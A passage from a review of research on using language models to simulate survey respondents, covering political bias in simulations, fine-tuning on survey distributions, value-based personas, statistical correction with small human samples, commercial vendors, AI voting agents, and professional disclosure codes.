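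This explanation is unlikely to account for everything, since Verasight's simulation understated the differences between parties instead of exaggerating them. Ratto found that the same models understated group differences on some topics, exaggerated them on others, and seldom identified which groups differed most. On certain questions, they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. This need not contradict the finding that models handle circumstances well, because whether someone can get a service when they need it is harder to infer from a demographic label than share ownership, which follows fairly directly from a high income.

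Users could correct for exaggerated or shrunken differences between groups if these errors were constant. Because the errors vary by topic and model, scaling all the differences by a fixed factor would fix some and worsen others.

### The liberal tilt

In Qu and Wang's American test, GPT-3.5-Turbo erred in a liberal direction on party choice and in a conservative direction on the environment. The simulated share for the Democrats was 16.33 points too high, while the share of personas that put the environment ahead of economic growth was 6.10 points too low. Only the first error fits the leftward lean that many researchers expect in simulated opinion.

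Much of the environmental error came from what the personas contained. In a two-option version without the five facts about environmental attitudes, the simulation matched 38.07% of the respondents. Qu and Wang's table gives no Cramér's V for this version. That measure of association is undefined when all the simulated answers are identical, so GPT-3.5-Turbo evidently gave every persona the same answer. The study's other scores are consistent with each other only if that answer was the environment, which about 38% of the real respondents chose.

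On this reading, the simulation was about 62 points too liberal with demographic facts alone and 6 points too conservative once it had the extra facts. That shift makes sense if most of the extra facts were about things people had not done. Few people join environmental organisations, donate to them or go on their demonstrations. Given that someone has done none of these, a model may predict that they prefer economic growth to protecting the environment, though plenty of people who never join anything still care about the environment. The conservative tilt would then reflect the choice of facts as much as the model's political leanings.

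Other studies also give mixed evidence on which way the models lean politically. GPT-3 underestimated the Republican share in 2016 and overestimated it in 2020, and the two simulations of the 2026 midterms leaned in opposite directions. According to the report quoted by FlowingData, even Verasight's best model in 2025 overstated disapproval of Trump. Outside the United States, GPT-3.5 overestimated the vote for the Greens and the Left in Germany, and in Kang's first simulations of Korean voters, the simulated moderates voted heavily for progressives.

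A large error for Republicans, like the one in the Pew data, could reflect either a liberal tilt or a caricature of Republicans as more conservative than they are. If 80% of Republicans hold a conservative view, a model with a liberal tilt might estimate 65%, and one that caricatures them might estimate 95%. Both estimates are off by 15 points, but shifting the simulated Republicans to the right would correct only the first and make the caricature worse.

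## Attempts to close the gap with survey data

Because no fixed adjustment removes simulation errors, researchers have used real survey answers to train the model, describe the people it simulates, or correct its totals afterwards. Much of this work uses American surveys, so a method that works may improve simulations only of the country that models already simulate best.

### Training a model on whole distributions

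A survey result is a set of percentages, but a model playing a persona usually gives one answer. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models to predict the percentages directly. Each prompt named a country and asked a World Values Survey (WVS) question with lettered options. The researchers took the model's probability for each letter, rescaled these to total 1, and adjusted the model to reduce their distance from the real shares:

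$$D=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it. The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical.

In Andorra, for example, 15% of people were very interested in politics, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. A model that gives each option 25% has a divergence of 0.03. One that gives "somewhat" 97% and the others 1% each has a divergence of 1.9, although it gets the most common answer right. Training on this target therefore penalizes a model for predicting near-unanimous answers when the population is divided.

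Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 150 questions in 46 countries. They held out eight African countries, a set of countries with medium GDP, and a block of questions from training. The table shows the results for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters, tuned to follow instructions) on a related measure where 1 is a perfect match.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country in prompt |
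|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

Training improved accuracy as much for African countries as for the rest, even though the training data contained none of them. Predicting answers to new questions was much harder than predicting answers from new countries. Training and testing on the Chinese questionnaire gave nearly the same average as using the English one (0.816 against 0.823), so the language of the questions made little difference.

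Even with a random wrong country in the prompt (last column), this model kept about 82% of its average improvement, and the other six kept between 47% and 90%. Much of what the models learned was how people in general answer such questions, rather than how Ethiopians and Tunisians differ. Their predictions also varied less from country to country than the real answers did.

### American data and European data

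In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used the same training target for groups within the United States. They trained on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's panel, with answers broken down by 22 groups. For their largest model, the Wasserstein distance from the real answers on other Pew questions fell from 0.138 to 0.094. The distance would be 0.178 if every option were given equal probability, and resampling the human respondents gives a floor of about 0.031.

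In a smaller model, training helped all 22 groups by similar amounts, closing between 38% and 54% of the distance to the floor for each. It helped age groups missing from the training data about as much. This is encouraging for groups that models simulate badly, but all the groups tested were American.

Suh and colleagues found that a random quarter of their questions produced about three quarters of the improvement. They calculate that one model would need 25 times the full collection, or about 80,000 questions, to reach a distance of 0.07. Cao and colleagues had 259 WVS questions to divide between training and testing, so a country whose main source is the WVS has far too little data of its own.

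More survey data is available for Europe. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on over 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. Imam founded the company that sells the model. It normally starts from the real national result for a question and predicts how a group, such as people in one age band, differs from it. On new questions, almost all from survey series used in training, the model misplaced 4.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.1% for a simple statistical model and 5.6% for giving every group the national result.

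Two general-purpose models without this training, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, were more accurate than Imam's on a sample of new questions. Like Imam's, they were given the national result, so none of these scores measures how well a model would do in a country with no survey result for the question.

### Higher accuracy with less variety

Training can also make simulated people more alike. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) trained models on individual WVS answers from 12 countries, using personas that described each respondent's values, religion and trust in others. The most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, matched 57.9% of the answers to six new questions, up from 49.7% before training. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6%.

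| Country | Agreement score | Share of the real spread of answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 53.5% | 87% |
| United States | 53.1% | 73% |
| Germany | 56.9% | 71% |
| China | 53.9% | 60% |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 25% |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 11% |

The model gave nearly all Nigerians the same answers, which many of them happened to share, so its higher agreement score for Nigerians than for Americans does not show that it simulates Nigerians better. On whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, it answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in every country, while Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

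A model that makes one best guess per persona inevitably loses some variety. Ziaei estimates that perfect guesses from these personas would keep about 31% of the spread, but the simulated answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya all kept less. The training data included answers from all three countries, so local data did not prevent this extra loss.

A shortage of text does not fully explain the gap either. The original Llama model behind Tulu 3 showed no gap in spread between Western and other countries. The gap appeared when developers trained the model to follow instructions, and survey training widened it. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, by contrast, one form of survey training left both groups of countries with 68% of the real spread. Cao and colleagues' training target should preserve variety better because it covers the whole distribution, but testing that would require training the same model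 both ways.

### Replacing demographics with a person's own words

Another approach gives the model more information about each person without changing the model itself. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised November 2026) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and repeated it two weeks later. Claude Opus 5.5 then answered 150 of the survey's questions as each participant, without seeing that person's answers to them.

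| Source of the answers | Agreement score | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Other researchers often cite the study's results in the form used in the last column, usually giving the 85% that an earlier version reported for interviews. This form makes every method look better than it is, because always guessing the most common answer already scores 75%. Demographics close 5% of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, an interview closes 50%, and an interview with survey answers closes 67%.

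Giving the model both the interview and the survey answers also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-simulated education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7. The interviews may not need to last a full two hours, because randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered the interview score by only 2.3 points. But all the participants were American, and every interview was in English.

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 28 of each respondent's answers to a 2024 election survey in Taiwan and asked them to predict 14 others. Despite the paper's title, both sets of questions came from the same survey. The prompts also showed how the population as a whole had answered.

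In Taiwan, the best model matched 52.1% of the answers, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents, which put it about 6 points ahead of the model. In Park and colleagues' study, the model with survey answers came within about 3 points of a similar statistical method. Claude Opus 5.5 is a stronger model and had more answers to work from, so the difference between the two gaps may have nothing to do with the country.

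The results for single questions point more clearly to a gap in local knowledge. The models were as accurate as the random forest at predicting which party respondents thought would best improve welfare. But the models averaged only 23% accuracy at predicting where respondents stood between independence and unification with China, compared with 56% for the random forest. Ku and colleagues mainly blame the 11-point scale, but the random forest used the same scale. Removing safety training made one model more accurate on this question and another less accurate, so training to avoid sensitive topics is not a sufficient explanation either.

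### Personas built from local values

The clearest gains for badly simulated countries come from *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos et al., 2026). The study sampled WVS respondents in ten countries and turned their answers about religion, authority, trust and similar subjects into short descriptions. Twelve models then answered other WVS questions as these people. For most combinations of model and country, the simulated averages were closer to the real ones than with personas based on demographics or a country label. Accuracy improved most in countries such as Ghana, narrowing their gap with the United Kingdom.

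Adding the person's nationality to these descriptions made only a modest difference. The models could apparently predict how someone with given values would answer, but were poor at estimating which values are common in Ghana, information that the survey supplied.

The form of the information also affects the results. Abels and colleagues got better results from written descriptions than from a list of the same answers. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye et al., 2025) converted up to 232 of a respondent's WVS answers into a life story and predicted other answers over 10% more accurately than a system that looked up relevant answers for each question.

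The value personas still produced too little variety. Making a model's probabilities more equal adds variety but pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, so Abels and colleagues adjusted them in a way that keeps the average fixed:

$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/T}e^{\beta r_k}$$

The model's original probability for answer $k$ is $p_k$, and $r_k$ is that answer's position on the scale. A larger $T$ spreads the answers out, and the researchers choose $\beta$ to keep the average unchanged. After they set $T$ using real answers to other questions, the simulated spread was much closer to the human one.

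### Correcting a large simulation with a small survey

Researchers can also correct a biased model's estimate by measuring its error on a few real people. Suppose that 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. The researchers ask 100 randomly chosen real people, and 48% support it, but the model predicted 60% for those same 100. The model overestimated their support by 12 points, so the researchers subtract 12 from 62 and estimate that 50% of the population supports the policy.

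The general formula, known as prediction-powered inference, lets researchers choose how far to rely on the model:

$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\bar s_N+\left(\bar y_n-\lambda\,\bar s_n\right)$$

Here $\bar s_N$ is the simulated average for the large sample (62%), $\bar y_n$ is the real average for the small sample (48%), and $\bar s_n$ is the simulated average for the same small sample (60%). Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives 50%, as above, and setting it to 0.5 gives 49%. Setting it to 0 gives the real average of 48% without using the model.

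With a random sample, the correction removes the bias on average, however bad the model is. Using the human answers alone also avoids that bias, so the simulation is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. This depends on how accurately the model predicts individual people's answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real answers across people, then with the best $\lambda$ and a very large simulation, $n$ human answers give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human answers without the simulation.

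| Correlation between simulated and real answers | What 100 human answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 101 |
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.70 | 196 |

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on an American diet survey and two Pew questions. Without it, four ways of simulating the answers gave average errors of 35% to 86% of the true value. Correction with 100 human answers cut these to between 3% and 5%. But the corrected estimates were on average only as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 human answers alone, and 114 in the best case. The best values of $\lambda$ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the 100 real people. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone.

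Correcting the national total can make the estimate for a group less accurate. In the diet survey, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues checked, but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for the seventh, women. They also tested different ways to split 1,000 human answers between training and correction, and using 200 for training and 800 for correction gave the lowest error.

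Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested correction outside the United States, on a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation. They used the answers of 74 respondents to correct simulations of the other 1,392. Real people rated the accuracy of false claims at 2.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. Correction moved the most biased simulation closer to the real average, from 1.77 to 2.12, but moved a good one further from it, from 2.02 to 2.11. All the corrected simulations based on prompting came out at 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests that they mostly reproduced the average of the 74 respondents.

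Choi and colleagues also trained a model on the same 74 people. The best version's scores for how well each person told true claims from false ones correlated with the real scores at 0.37, but at only 0.17 among conservatives. They report that a training method from *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reduces the real data needed by 53% to 69%. One version of that method still requires some real answers to the question being studied.

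### Countries with little survey data

A survey of 100 people is affordable in many places, and using it to correct a simulation gives valid totals even for a country that models simulate badly, but the simulation adds the least there. In Wang's European test, the typical correlation within a country was only about 0.08, even with labelled scales. At that correlation, adding the simulation would make 100 human answers about as informative as 101, so it would be simpler to publish the survey alone.

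The other remedies can use some information from other countries. Cao and colleagues improved predictions for African countries without training on African answers, and researchers can build Abels and colleagues' personas from a single good values survey and reuse them for many later questions. But only eight of the 65 countries in Cao and colleagues' data are African. For a country that the WVS has never covered, researchers have no local respondents from whom to build value personas, and no real answers to check whether training on other countries has helped. Simulation would be most useful in such countries because they have so few surveys, but the lack of data also makes it hardest to improve there.

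Poor survey data can also make a simulation worse. Nicholson and Huang's list experiment suggests that direct questions overstate trust in China's central government. Correcting a simulation with those answers would move it towards the inflated figure, even if its original estimate was closer to what people privately think.

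## Simulated publics in campaigns, polling and policy

Companies already sell simulations of political opinion, and most of the known sellers and users are in the United States and Britain. Tests on American voters are only a partial guide to how well these products work in Britain, where people speak English but several parties win substantial shares of the vote.

### Who sells simulated opinion and who uses it

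Aaru, a billion-dollar start-up in New York, runs simulations to predict election results, turnout and much else. *It’s kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), a New Statesman article, quotes the company's claim that its technology is "used to select candidates for office", but names no candidates. In March 2026, the news site Axios cited an Aaru figure indicating that most people trust their doctors and nurses, and presented it as the opinion of American adults. Axios later added an editor's note saying that Aaru is an AI simulation firm, according to Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*

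In Britain, the research company Prime Radiant told Key in May 2026 that it was working on tools for a mayoral election that would let canvassers ask simulated residents which topics to bring up on each street. The polling company Ipsos experimented with AI personas during the 2024 general election. In Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, four out of five personas switched to a candidate from a new party after reading statements from local candidates. Real voters seldom change party that easily, so the personas probably gave too much weight to the statements in the prompt. Ipsos cautions that personas cannot fully replicate human decisions and expects them to be most useful in early creative work.

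Much of the money is in market research. In 2024 YouGov bought Yabble, a synthetic-response company founded in New Zealand, and YouGov's competitor Savanta now sells "Virtual Personas". Wang and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report that the start-up Simile raised $200 million in 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, five months after raising $100 million.

There is less evidence of use in government. Key repeats a 2025 Spectator report that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. A former Downing Street adviser founded Electric Twin, which sells synthetic audiences. Neither is evidence that a simulation has changed a policy. Jon Nash, a co-founder of Prime Radiant, says policymakers have little interest in synthetic data because it lacks credibility.

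Political strategists were interested before most of these products existed. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) quotes a strategist who had worked on campaigns in 2016 and 2019. In 2022 he questioned synthetic swing voters and Trump supporters and found their answers indistinguishable from those of real people. This is a weak test, since GPT-3 passed a similar one but predicted independents' votes little better than chance.

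### The case for asking a simulation

Supporters of simulated publics mostly point to speed and cost. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026), published in a campaign trade magazine, describes a campaign manager who wants to know the morning after a debate what undecided voters now think. A model answers within minutes, while a survey takes time and money. Writers for Harvard's Ash Center expect politicians to ask a chatbot what people think instead of waiting for the results of last week's survey. Governments might also value secrecy. Key notes that British ministers seem to leak Budget measures to see how people react, whereas businesses already test confidential ideas on synthetic audiences.

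Testing a questionnaire is a more modest and safer use of simulated respondents. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) wrote *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* as guidance for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). They describe researchers having a model fill in a draft survey many times to find ambiguous wording, questions that lead to the wrong follow-up, and excessive length. The model's mistakes about public opinion do limited damage because real people still answer the final survey. But they warn that relying too much on simulated respondents can pull the wording towards the model's assumptions.

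Supporters also hope to simulate groups that are hard to reach. Rothschild and colleagues see some promise in this, but suspect that the more expensive a group is to survey, the less accurately models simulate it. If so, simulation saves the most money where it is least reliable. They add that online panels of real people are still fairly cheap.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton told Key that combining real and synthetic respondents is "kind of like magic", because it can enlarge a sample without, in theory, making it less accurate. Krsteski and colleagues measured small gains from such combinations.

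Critics worry that simulations will fail on events unlike anything in the training text. Fintan Smith, a co-founder of the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, thinks a simulation could handle a routine market-research tracker but could not predict how voters would react if party leaders ran around Westminster in chicken costumes. Porter is more concerned about answers that sound reasonable but are wrong. He cites the study by Bisbee and colleagues, in which 48% of the relationships estimated from simulated answers differed significantly from those in ANES. Nearly a third of the relationships that differed pointed in the opposite direction. A campaign that used simulated answers to choose its audience could target the people least receptive to its message.

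Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, an essay in Nature. They see the replacement of human respondents as a real risk, but note that survey research has adapted to new technology many times before. The essay contains no new data, and five of its nine authors also worked on the AAPOR guidance, so the two publications are not independent.

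### When a party can use a synthetic focus group

Political parties use focus groups, discussions among typically six to ten people, partly to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of rules for parties that would always require real people for this purpose, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift away from their assigned personas and suppress minority views.

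The other purpose is to compare messages or strategies. The rules for this use depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how closely the simulation is tied to data about real people.

| What depends on the result | Minimum recommended |
|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Personas made from a prompt, or simulations built on data about real people |
| Limited, reversible choices, such as scheduling | Simulations built on such data, preferably with a quick check against real people |
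| High-stakes choices, such as paid advertising and targeting | A check against real people, then live groups or experiments before any launch |

In an example from Novelli and colleagues, a party uses simulated swing voters to compare three messages. Message C attracts little interest, and the party takes the strongest option to three live focus groups. Novelli and colleagues class the simulated comparison as the lowest risk because its results stay inside the party. But if real swing voters would have liked C best, the party may never find out. Including one or two rejected messages in the live sessions would show how often the simulation discards good ones.

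The paper also describes two risks within the party. Since simulations are cheap to repeat, a faction could keep commissioning them until one supports its position. And if a simulation takes hours while a focus group takes weeks, strategists may gradually lose the skill of interpreting real conversations. Novelli and colleagues infer both risks from how parties and automation work, not from observed cases. They concede that a party that has never done such research might gain from a cheap substitute.

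### AI agents that vote on a person's behalf

Some researchers want AI to represent individual citizens. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies digital twins that represent a person's political preferences and act as assistants or intermediaries in democratic decisions. *Habermolt* (2026) explores delegating deliberation to AI representatives.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) of the University of Leeds tested how fairly such agents would represent different groups. They used data on 10,912 ANES respondents from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model received each respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, then chose between the two main candidates.

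For 2020, both models matched about 85% of the votes, and Claude's overall Democratic share was only 3.1 points off. But Claude underestimated the Democratic share by 10.6 points among men and by 10.8 points among people with no more than a high-school education, and overestimated it by 3.5 points among women. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans by almost 14 points, although that figure comes from only 89 people.

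Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a poll, but that doesn't help someone whose agent backs the wrong candidate. At 85% accuracy, this would happen to about 15 in every 100 people. An earlier study by Majumdar and colleagues found that AI-generated choices matched human ones more consistently for the group than for individuals. The Leeds team points out that combining votes removes random errors, but not errors that consistently favour one side within a group.

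The obvious remedies did not work. Asking Claude five times about each person made little difference, because it gave the same answer every time for over 99% of people. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community more than doubled the error for Native Americans, from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

Leaving sensitive facts out of the personas is not a reliable way to make the agents fairer. Removing gender reduced Claude's largest gender error from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and removing education reduced its largest education error from 10.9 to 3.9 points. But when race was removed, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from almost exactly right to 18.5 points too low.

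The study excluded people who did not vote or who chose a third candidate, and it leaves other countries and multi-party systems to future work. An agent that can choose only between the two main candidates would mispredict every vote for a third candidate.

### How uneven accuracy could do harm

Suppose a party uses a simulation to estimate how many voters under 30 would support it if it promised to freeze rents. The simulation estimates 40%, but the true share is 28%. If this group casts 15% of the votes, the error changes the national estimate by only 1.8 points, so a comparison with ordinary polls would probably not reveal it. The party then builds its youth campaign around rents and neglects an issue that would have won more votes.

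Researchers have observed the first part of this path. GPT-3.5-Turbo simulated young voters worst, and the Leeds team found large errors for some groups despite a small overall error. The lost votes are still hypothetical, but campaigns seldom publish the research behind their decisions, so such a mistake could easily go unreported.

A published simulated poll could hurt a small party even if the party never used simulations itself. If such a poll put a German party with 6% support at 2%, some supporters might switch to a larger party to avoid wasting their votes. If more than one in six did so, the party would fall below the 5% threshold.

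Parts of this path have also occurred, but in separate cases. Kang's simulation of the 2017 South Korean election gave Ahn Cheol-soo almost no support, but Kang ran it years later, so it could not have affected the result. Axios published a simulated figure without labelling it as simulated, but the figure was about health care. AAPOR (2026) reports that in August an organisation admitted producing fake polls, which at least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a candidate had shared. AAPOR does not say that AI produced the numbers, but the case shows how easily poll results can spread when there were no respondents. The effect on a small party's vote is still hypothetical. Models sometimes overestimate a third candidate, so the effect could also be the reverse.

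Averaging several simulated polls might not improve accuracy. The poll aggregator 50+1 excludes them because averaging works best when pollsters make different mistakes, and synthetic results do not have the same kind of errors as real polls. Several companies using the same model could all misjudge support for the same party.

The third path begins with a company that validates its method on American voters and sells it in, say, Slovakia. The buyer sees an accuracy of 85% and assumes the method will be about as accurate locally. Because there are few local polls for comparison, nobody notices the error before the election. This sale is hypothetical, but von der Heyde and colleagues did find that simulations of the 2024 European elections were less accurate for Eastern Europe.

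Novelli and colleagues' rules classify a tool by the data behind it rather than by its measured accuracy, so a simulation built from Slovak census records could meet the standard for limited decisions and still misjudge Slovak parties. One successful local test would not be enough to show that a simulation is reliable. Porter cites a 2025 study in Chile in which simulated answers matched real ones very well on some questions about trust, but accuracy varied considerably between questions and demographic groups.

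In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, says that politicians may ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns of an "epistemic collapse" in which opinion research loses its connection to people. Both are predictions, and they would be difficult to test because researchers would have to separate the influence of simulated opinion from that of everything else politicians say.

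### What professional bodies require

AAPOR's members amended their code of ethics in June 2026, three months after the Axios article. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must disclose whether a sample is wholly or partly AI-generated, how they generated the responses and how many human responses they collected.

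They must also explain how they validated the AI's output, but the code allows them to report that this information is unknown or unavailable. It does not require a test in each country, so a researcher could comply while using a method that nobody has tested on the population in question, as long as they disclose this.

Rothschild and colleagues' guidance comes closer to asking for local testing. They call it crucial to check predictions against people from the target population, and warn that a model can become less accurate when the language or population changes. For a Slovak election, this would mean testing the method on Slovak voters. But the guidance is for survey designers, and the report states that it does not address vendors directly.

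The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and the market-research association Esomar publish a more international code, the *ICC/ESOMAR International Code on Market, Opinion and Social Research and Data Analytics* (2025). According to the code, Esomar represents over 750 companies in more than 130 countries. The ICC says the code applies to clients as well as researchers. Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* lists the code's main duties on AI, which require researchers to tell the public when published results use synthetic data and to disclose gaps, blind spots and the extent of human oversight. That list does not include testing by country. Esomar's separate guidance for buyers covers validation and limitations, according to Research World's *World Standards Day 2025*, so a client can use it to ask a vendor for local results.
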